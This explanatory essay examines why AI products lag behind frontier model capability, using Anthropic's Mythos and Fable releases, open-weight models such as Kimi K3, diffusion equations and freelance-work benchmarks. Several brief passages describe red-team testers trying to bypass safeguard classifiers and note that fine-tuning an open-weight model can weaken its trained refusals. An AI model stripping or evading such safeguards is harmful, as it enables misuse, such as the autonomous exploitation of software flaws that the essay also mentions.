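# The gap between what frontier AI models can do and what AI products deliver, and how open-weight models affect it

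## How AI capability reaches the people who use it

AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. *Frontier models* are the most capable ones that exist at a given time. Nearly all people and firms use them through a *product layer* of apps, agents, interfaces and links to other software. What they get out of the models also depends on price, rules and whether anyone has adapted the work to suit them. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use *diffusion*. The diffusion of AI has fallen well behind its capability, meaning the strongest models can do much more than most people and firms get from them.

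Could the gap between what frontier models can do and what AI products deliver close so suddenly that people outside the AI industry notice a change in their work, in prices, in security or in daily life within a few months? The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by only months. Because they follow so closely, they might make a sudden change more likely by making new abilities cheap and hard to restrict, or less likely by spreading those abilities earlier and in smaller steps.

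### From a private model to routine use

A new capability usually reaches the developer's staff first, then the paying public, then the organisations that build it into their work. At some point, another developer publishes a downloadable model that can do much the same. Anthropic's Mythos models of 2026 are a useful example because Anthropic dated nearly every step, though they are not quite typical, since their hacking ability made the company more cautious than usual.

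Claude Mythos Preview began as a *private model*, one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model showed early signs of unusual ability during training. The company worried that it might damage internal systems, so it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but declined to sell it, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access for defensive security work.

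The public got a model of this class on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's own engineers. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) expects the leading developers to gain commercially from having the best coding tools before anyone else can buy them. Gian Segato of Anthropic said in a talk, covered in ShiftMag's *Gian Segato, Anthropic*, that the company had also developed most of its flagship features months before users had them, so a new product is a good guide to where AI stood some time ago.

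Claude Fable 5, released in June, is a *closed model*, meaning customers can use it only through Anthropic's own service or a licensed partner's. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for trusted security partners, but has much heavier safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government, outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the safeguards.

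Safeguards of this kind take time to prepare before launch, and afterwards they widen the gap between what a model can do and what customers get from it. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

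Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

When the model returned, its use was limited. For the first week of July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) put its price at double that of Opus 4.8. For developers who build on the model, *Behold Mythos!* gives the price as $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. These prices reflect a shortage of computing power. Second Thoughts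 estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and finds that demand has grown faster because an agent may work for hours on a single instruction.

A model that people can buy may still lack the software that makes it useful. It can answer a question or summarise a document by itself, but to carry out a project it needs a *harness*, software that supplies tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. Anthropic's best-known harness, Claude Code, started as a side experiment by Boris Cherny, an engineer who joined the company in September 2024. He built a small program that ran in a text window to learn how to send requests to Anthropic's models. Casey Newton writes in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from around late May 2026, that a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal version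 on its first day.

That is very fast, but these were programmers at an AI company. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in 2025, and people with no programming background began using it to file taxes and book theatre tickets. The company did not launch Cowork, essentially the same tool with a friendlier interface, until January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Testing adds a further delay because the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's staff first and ships only the ones that staff keep using, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

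Routine use inside an organisation brings slower, more mundane obstacles. Cherny told Fortune (2026) in June that once Claude Code had taken over writing code at Anthropic, checking the code became the constraint. The company set several instances of Claude to review it, with a human giving final approval, and the next problems were maintainability and security. Anthropic should be close to the easiest case. Cherny told Platformer that he works on fairly simple, recent software, and that the model still makes mistakes for customers with large, complicated code, such as NASA.

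Trust concerns and legal review can keep a company's employees from using a new model. Microsoft's engineers had been using Claude Code widely, but when Fable 5 came out, the company reportedly restricted employees from using it while legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic handles data. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the main concern was Anthropic's practice of keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic keeps them to catch people misusing the model. This safety measure helped get the model released, but it also delayed its use at one of the largest potential customers.

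In a talk on 1 June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, listed obstacles that he thinks better models do not remove, including old computer systems, human oversight, and workflows that people have to redesign. Microsoft summarised the talk in *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*. Cherny thinks the companies that gain most have put AI at the centre of their work, including how new staff learn the job. "You have to change all the business processes, and that takes time," he told Platformer.

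Both men work for companies that sell AI, so it suits them to say that the models are ready and customers are not. The simpler explanation, that the models are still too unreliable for much of the work, deserves equal attention. Cherny's remark about complicated code gives it some support.

### What "overhang" means

On 18 January 2026, OpenAI urged the world to keep track of the *capability overhang*. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term for the gap between what AI systems can do now and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written of a "model overhang", Storyboard18 reported.

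OpenAI has used "capability overhang" in more than one sense. Its report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), from the same month, defines the term more narrowly, as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, uses it for the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else.

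The difference matters when interpreting figures. OpenAI's most quoted figure, that a typical power user uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as a typical user, compares two groups of customers. Both groups may be far below what the models can do, or the power users may simply be spending more, and OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy. The definition of 18 January is the most useful of the three because it concerns the value users receive, but it is also the hardest to measure.

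In earlier writing about AI, "overhang" referred to unused computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone writes the software for them. Many such systems could then run almost as soon as the first one existed. Alignment Forum's *Computing Overhang* defines the term similarly, as a situation in which new algorithms suddenly use existing computing power far more efficiently, and refers readers to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* when discussing how abruptly machines might surpass people. Later writers used the term in enough different ways that participants in the online discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* tried to distinguish its meanings. One participant proposed a separate meaning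 for the years before human-level AI, in which an overhang exists if somebody could find a sufficient algorithm before training runs have grown as large as they can.

A hardware overhang is computing power that lacks the software to use it, while a capability overhang is ability in existing models that people leave unused. The two can move in opposite directions, and in 2026 they seem to have done so, with plenty of unused ability in the models and not enough chips. Second Thoughts estimates that a software engineer running several agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. If all casual users began to work like that engineer, there would not be enough computing power to serve them. This limits how fast the gap could close, at least for the most demanding uses.

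*Product overhang* is a narrower idea and comes from Cherny. He explained to Platformer that a model can already do something, but nobody has built the product that lets it do so. Envisioning's glossary entry *Product Overhang* (2026) connects the term with a talk he gave at the start-up investor Y Combinator around the launch of Claude Opus 5 that summer. He had already used it in the Platformer interview and, before that, on Y Combinator's podcast, in an episode that Alastair's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* dates to 17 February.

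The glossary's examples show how a product can hold a model back. A chat window is a poor fit for a model that can write whole files. Users may never try a task with a new model because last year's model failed at it. The harness can also hinder the model. When Opus 5 arrived, Anthropic deleted 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code because the new model did those things without being told.

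It is harder to say how much a new product can reduce the capability overhang by itself. Cherny recalls sensing a product overhang when he started on Claude Code, but he also says that the model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do little more than complete a programmer's line of code. Much of what Claude Code later achieved must have come from better models. Still, a small team can fix a bad product in weeks or months, and OpenAI is counting on better products to reduce the overhang. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, sets out its plan for that year. Product teams can do little about a customer's compliance department, an export order or the supply of chips, which also contribute to the overhang.

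### What open weights are

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They are stored in a data file, which for practical purposes is the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) places Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the most powerful open-weight models up to that time, and closer than before to the best American models.

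Kimi K3 is a "copy" of an American frontier model only in a loose sense, because Moonshot trained its own model without access to Anthropic's weights. Second Thoughts wrote a couple of months before K3 that Chinese developers appeared to rely on American models, partly by using them to generate training data. The same essay warns that Chinese models tend to do better on standard tests than in real work, so when an open-weight model has "caught up" depends on who is measuring and how.

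A firm that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular job. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that firms can do this with K3. The firm's data then never has to leave its own systems, which would remove the objection that kept Microsoft's staff from using Fable 5.

People who run a downloaded model also control its safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers and 30-day records work because every request passes through Anthropic's computers, but someone running a downloaded model can leave such systems out. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken this safeguard. A developer also can't take back a model that others have downloaded. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for all its customers on the day the order arrived, but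 Moonshot could not do that with copies of K3 on other people's disks.

Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can seldom check what went into a model or rebuild it. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls this "open distribution". Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with the weights. Licences can also carry conditions. The licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name, and K3's also has terms for large firms, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

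K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take twenty of them to hold the weights alone. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop or a phone, but most people who want one of the largest will have to rent it from a company with the servers. To them it will look like any other online service, except that several companies may compete to sell it.

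## Why steady progress could be felt as sudden change

Even if frontier models improve at a steady pace from now on, people outside the AI industry could still feel a sudden change. They notice how people and firms use AI, and that use can lag behind the models' abilities for years and then catch up in months. Investors and employers can also act early, based on what they think the models will soon do.

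The main objection is that organisations have taken decades to absorb every important technology of the past two centuries. This is a strong objection, but it applies to some AI users much more than others.

### Ability that piles up

The capability overhang grows when models improve and shrinks when people work out how to use them. Call the gap G. If models gain g units of ability a year, and people close the gap at a rate k, then

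dG/dt = g − kG

The gap stops growing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at G = g/k. From then on, use rises as fast as ability but lags it by 1/k years. The rate k stands for everything between a model and its users, including product quality, price, rules and firms' willingness to rearrange their work.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose ability grows by g = 10 units a year, and use catches up at a yearly rate of k = 0.5 times the gap. The gap settles at 20 units, so use trails ability by two years. If a new kind of product then makes the models far easier to use and raises k to 4, the gap shrinks toward 2.5 units, and most of that drop happens within months.

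| Time since the new product | Rise in use if k stays at 0.5 | Rise in use if k goes to 4 | Gap left if k goes to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| 6 months | 5 | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 10 | 27.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 20 | 37.5 | 2.5 |

Over the first year, use rises by about 27 units instead of 10, and half of that rise comes in the first three months. The models improve by the usual 10 units. In the second year, little of the gap is left to close, so growth in use returns to about 10 units.

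The speed of a change in k matters as much as its size. If k rose gradually from 0.5 to 4 over ten years, the gap would shrink by nearly the same amount, but use would grow by just under 12 units a year on average, and hardly anyone would notice. A leap in ability also takes time to raise use while k is low. If the models gained an extra 20 units overnight and k stayed at 0.5, use would rise by about 18 units in the first year, and the rest would follow over several more years. New products are therefore at least as important to watch as new models for signs of sudden change.

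In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology and doubt that AI will bring sudden change, gave a small example. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a switch that picks the right model automatically. GPT-5 was also a new model, which may explain some of the increase, but much of the earlier obstacle seems to have been that users had to choose a thinking model from a menu.

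The equation leaves a lot out. It gives every unit of unused ability the same value, but people presumably take up the best uses first, so the rest of the gap may be worth less than its size suggests. It also leaves out any limit on computing power. Just after k rises in the example, use grows at 80 units a year, eight times the earlier rate. The chip shortage of 2026 would probably prevent growth that fast in the use of agents that run for hours.

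### Long tasks and the last hard part

An agent that fixes a program or plans a trip has to get many steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Someone testing the model one step at a time would see an improvement of less than one percentage point, while someone giving it whole jobs would see it go from failing most of the time to being fairly dependable.

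This can happen even when the model improves steadily. If the error rate per step starts at 4% and halves every year, the success rate on the 100-step task rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over the next four years. A firm that needs the agent to succeed more than half the time gets no benefit from the first two years of progress, but the agent becomes worth using in the third.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents can notice a failed step and try again. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of those errors completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. A better harness can therefore bring an agent above the threshold with no change to the model.

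The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that the whole economy would jump at once. An agent that gets 99% of steps right already completes 90% of ten-step tasks, but even at 99.9% it completes only 37% of thousand-step tasks. Agents therefore become reliable enough for different jobs in different years, and firms also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Each user may feel a jump while the effect across the economy grows smoothly. Many people would feel a jump together only if many tasks were of similar length and difficulty, or if one improvement helped with all of them.

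Jobs can also have a threshold. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person still has to do the remaining tenth, output per person can rise tenfold at most, and the employer still needs the person. Automating the last tenth removes that limit. The general formula, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up a fraction f of the work by a factor s speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s).

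This formula can be applied to software development. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes research on 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. If lines of code are a fair guide to speed, which is doubtful, the formula implies that writing code used to take about 26% of the time needed to produce a release. That share is plausible, since estimates from earlier studies of how much of their time developers spend writing code range from 9% to 61%.

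The other three-quarters of the work would then limit the pace of releases. If a later product sped up that part eightfold too, releases would rise from 1.3 to 8 times the original level. The second improvement need not be a bigger technical advance than the first, but its effect would be far more visible.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will take over the rest of the job like this. They picture software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, build it and then deliver something they can answer for. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. It can also take over some decisions, but they argue that once every competitor can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Accountability stays with people because law and custom can keep it there however good the models become.

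In a note on Anthropic's chart of AI automation, Narayanan says he expects that even automating every well-defined task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the loosely defined work in between. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams, and that these teams ship somewhat faster but have not been transformed.

That precedent shows that writing code was not the last bottleneck, but it leaves open whether there is one. The accountability claim is convincing for a bank or a hospital, but less so for someone making a program for their own use. The claim that human effort always moves to harder decisions is difficult to test, because any work people still do after an advance seems to confirm it.

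### Acting on expectations

Share prices can change before anybody uses AI differently, because they depend on the profits investors expect companies to make in the future. If investors expect a firm to earn 100 a year indefinitely, its shares are worth 1,000 in total at a discount rate of 10%. If they come to believe that AI will wipe out its profits after five years, the value falls to 379, even though the firm has not lost any customers. If they see only a one-in-five chance of that outcome, the value still falls by 12%.

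Software companies faced a fear of this kind, nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse". Narayanan recalls people thinking that customers would use AI to write their own programs and drop their suppliers, which he says has not happened. Expectations can cause a sudden fall even if they later prove mistaken, and people who sold shares or lost their jobs in the meantime will still have felt it.

Employers' plans can work in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

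The survey answers may not be reliable. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained hiring freezes or layoffs, because it is better received than financial trouble. The payments company Block credited AI when it announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York State asks firms that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms have obvious reasons not to tick it, so the true effect could be well above New York's figure and well below the earlier survey's.

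Expectations would probably affect hiring first. Firing people is expensive and loses knowledge the firm needs, so a company that expects to need fewer staff can stop replacing those who leave. Existing employees might barely notice, while graduates looking for a first job could find that the openings had disappeared within a year.

### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the stored-ability argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but he uses the term to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

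Part of his forecast depends on larger computers and more efficient algorithms, and the rest on what he calls "unhobbling", fixing the obvious things that stop a model from using ability it already has. He cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on a set of tasks for agents. The raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them. The same underlying model completed 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and agent software.

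Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a bright new employee who arrived five minutes ago. It has not read the company's documents or talked to colleagues. It can think usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes but not for weeks, and it can't operate a computer as a person does. He expected developers to fix all of this and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a firm, learns how the firm works, uses the same software as everyone else and finishes large projects alone.

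The models in between would be harder to use, because firms would have to change workflows and build new systems around them. Aschenbrenner thinks this tedious work could well take longer than the remaining improvements to AI. Many firms would still be doing it when the drop-in worker arrived and made it unnecessary. The economic value of AI would then jump in a way he calls "somewhat discontinuous".

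In the equation, k stays low while the models are awkward to use, so a large gap builds up before a product arrives with a much higher k. Expecting such a product might make the jump bigger, because a manager who expects a drop-in worker in two years has a good reason not to spend those years rebuilding the company around a weaker model.

Aschenbrenner presented all this as plausible but very uncertain. He allowed that progress might stall for lack of training data, or that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots. He also thought regulation and social choices could easily slow AI in medicine and law. By 2026 agents could work for hours on one instruction, so developers had made real progress on his list. But Cherny and Scott were still telling customers to redesign their processes, which nobody would need to do for a true drop-in worker.

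Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of this idea. They wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that firms cannot skip the careful evaluation and integration of an agent just because it is very capable. Narayanan explained why in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk. He said an AI system can learn to handle the odd cases that come up in a job, but it will often have to learn them inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast it can learn. Cotra asked what would happen if models got better at carrying over skills from areas where training data is easy to collect.

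Much of the dispute depends on the answer to her question. If skills carry over well, one new model could raise k in thousands of firms in the same month. If they don't, each firm has to learn slowly to use the technology for itself, and Aschenbrenner's boom becomes a long series of small ones.

### Frequent releases

Developers might soften a sudden change by not letting ability build up in private. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to release successively more powerful systems because a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put rules in place. It also hoped to avoid the world having only one chance to get things right. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Astral Codex Ten* that preparing is easier when people have concrete AI systems to think about.

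Frequent releases do most to reduce sudden jumps in use when people adopt new abilities quickly. Suppose a developer keeps 20 units of ability private for two years and then releases all of it. If people adopt quickly (k = 4), use rises by 12.6 units in the next three months. Had the developer released 2.5 units every quarter, use would never have risen by more than 2.5 units in a quarter. If people adopt slowly (k = 0.5), even the single large release adds only about 2.4 units in its first three months, because slow adoption already spreads the increase over time.

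Frequent releases also do little about abilities that are already public but unused, because customers can get every new model on the day it comes out and still use AI as they did the year before. OpenAI had spent years following its own advice to release models frequently when it warned of a capability overhang in January 2026.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that releasing models could also empower malicious people, disrupt the economy or speed up an unsafe race, and that it would change its plans significantly if these risks came to outweigh the benefits. Anthropic made a similar judgement in April 2026 when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

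According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI came to see its 2019 decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model as too cautious, a result of thinking of AGI as a single sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that GPT-2 had been released in stages and was an early example of the gradual approach. On his account, a developer can release models gradually and still hold one back while learning more.

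Gradual release would be harder if AI began to speed up its own development, because each step would be larger or come sooner. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. Its later statement *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society's defences can keep up. The statement also says that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher and expects that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

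### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The word "normal" is a little misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers must first invent a method, then companies must turn it into products, individuals must learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws must change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress at the first doesn't raise the limits on the others. They note in their newsletter that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

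Their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey buildings, but this required new factories and managers who knew how to run them.

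IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts the delay at nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station. David wrote when economists were trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* applies his answer to the same complaint about AI. The IMF (2025) finds a similar pattern in three technologies. Steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines, and computing changed how firms run their offices, and each reorganisation took time.

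The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have studied this delay most closely. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* asks why productivity growth had fallen by half or more across the rich countries while AI was advancing impressively, and concludes that the biggest reason is probably the time it takes to put new technologies to work. In a later paper, they named the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

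A hypothetical firm has a hundred employees who produce 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work to redesign its processes around AI, and output drops to 90. Official statistics record a 10% fall in productivity because they count the wages of those ten people but not the redesigned processes, which are a valuable asset. Two years later, the new processes are in place, the ten return to their normal work, and the firm produces 120 units a year. The statistics then show a rise of a third, which overstates the improvement because they never counted the investment behind it. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

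The J-curve fits the theory of sudden change quite well, though it is usually treated as a reason for patience. Firms do the slow work out of sight, and the gains arrive later and faster than the effort that produced them. If firms start at different times, the gains will look gradual across the economy as a whole. But if most of an industry starts rebuilding in the same year, after the same product launch, customers and competitors could feel the gains as a jump.

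The slow view has held up reasonably well since 2025. Federal Reserve economists, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that employment of US software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace would depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

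Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that if AI could improve itself without limit, there might be "some discontinuities in impact", even with slow diffusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that their framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs, though he still sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

They had also attributed the common impression that AI is spreading extremely fast to a cognitive bias, but they concede in their newsletter that they were wrong. People who took up the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to get cheaper and first tried it at work or at a friend's house. AI companies now release each new ability to everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it while others warn them about being left behind. Even if most people decide against it, and the figures showing slow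 adoption are therefore correct, they will still have felt a sudden change.

### Where one person can act alone

The historical cases are good evidence that k is low when a whole organisation has to change, but they are less useful for predicting what individuals will do. A factory owner in 1900 needed a new building to get the most out of electricity, while a freelance translator needs only a subscription and an afternoon. Economists' records are also averages over whole countries and many years, so they could look smooth even if one occupation collapsed in a few months.

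A small group of quick users can account for much of the early uptake. Suppose a new model adds 10 units of ability. Individuals can use 2 of them by themselves (k = 4), and organisations can use the other 8 (k = 0.5). After three months, individuals have taken up 1.3 units and organisations 0.9. Organisations are well ahead by the end of the year, but if the change comes as a shock, people will probably notice it in those first months.

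Some of these individuals can affect many people who don't use AI. A trader who finds a profitable use for a model doesn't need anyone else to reorganise, and everyone in the market sees the price move. Attackers are also likely to adopt AI quickly, since they have no legal department to consult and can tolerate an agent that fails 63% of the time if they have a thousand targets. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits depend a good deal on people being held accountable for their mistakes, which criminals try to avoid.

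In such cases, slow adoption by organisations offers no protection and can make things worse. A hospital that takes two years to adopt an AI tool for writing letters loses some convenience, but if it takes as long to adopt tools for finding and fixing security flaws in its computers, attackers who learned to use the same model in a week can exploit those flaws in the meantime.

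## What tests show about the size of the gap

A model might score well on tests and still get little use for two reasons. Products may lag behind what the model can do, which creates a capability overhang, or the score may overstate the model's abilities, in which case customers are right not to use it.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are poor at distinguishing these. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

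Tests on real work are more useful. Researchers give an agent a whole job and good tools, then ask whether a client or employer would accept the result. If the agent fails under those conditions, old computer systems and legal caution don't explain the failure. If it succeeds but people still don't use it, the obstacle lies somewhere between the model and its users. Researchers can also keep the model the same and change only the harness, or the way people use it, to see how much more it can do.

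### Freelance projects

The broadest test of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it by recruiting 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and buying samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, a few of them from other sources, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, though some took more than 100. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

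An agent receives the brief and the files and must hand in finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Projects get no partial credit, and the share that pass is called the automation rate.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Together those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Models already did very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so anyone who judged them by those tests would have badly overestimated what they could do for a paying client.

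The judges found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent produced eight seconds of video for a client who wanted eight minutes. A better harness could plausibly catch an empty file or a missing part, but it could do less about drawings that looked like a child's, which suggest that the model itself wasn't good enough.

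The rate then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Cowork, reached 4.2%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that created the index with the company Scale AI, published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It reported that, among newer models, GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Fable 5 on 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of about one project. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

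A rise like this can change whether the agent is worth paying for. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, a client who also paid for the failures would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same cost per attempt, the figure would be about $360, well below the average price but still above the median. These are upper limits, since many attempts cost less than the cap, but they leave out the time it takes to find the failures. The judges needed an average of 11 minutes per project, and they could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have.

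So if clients kept ignoring Fable 5.2, an overhang could well be part of the reason. An overhang would hardly explain why clients ignored the agents of 2025, which failed at almost everything.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out anything that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. An agent could pass every project and still do those parts of a job badly. The judging may also get harder. The three judges agreed 94% of the time in 2025, but agreeing is easy when nearly all the work is bad, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

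### Partial credit

Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high on the index as its predecessor, but the two models' scores were much closer on some other tests. Anthropic's results include AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Graders for AA-Briefcase check each piece of work against a list of requirements, so an agent can earn credit for work that is only partly right. On AutomationBench, which tests agents on tasks involving several business apps, an agent has to meet every requirement to pass.

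| Test | What earns the score | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Partial credit on each task | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| AutomationBench | Every requirement met | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole project acceptable to a client | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose by 5 points with partial credit and by 20 points or more without it. One would expect this if many jobs had been failing because of one or two remaining mistakes, as in the earlier calculation about long tasks. But the tests also cover different work. The index contains a lot of visual design, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and making animations, so some of the increase may come from new skills that an office test wouldn't measure.

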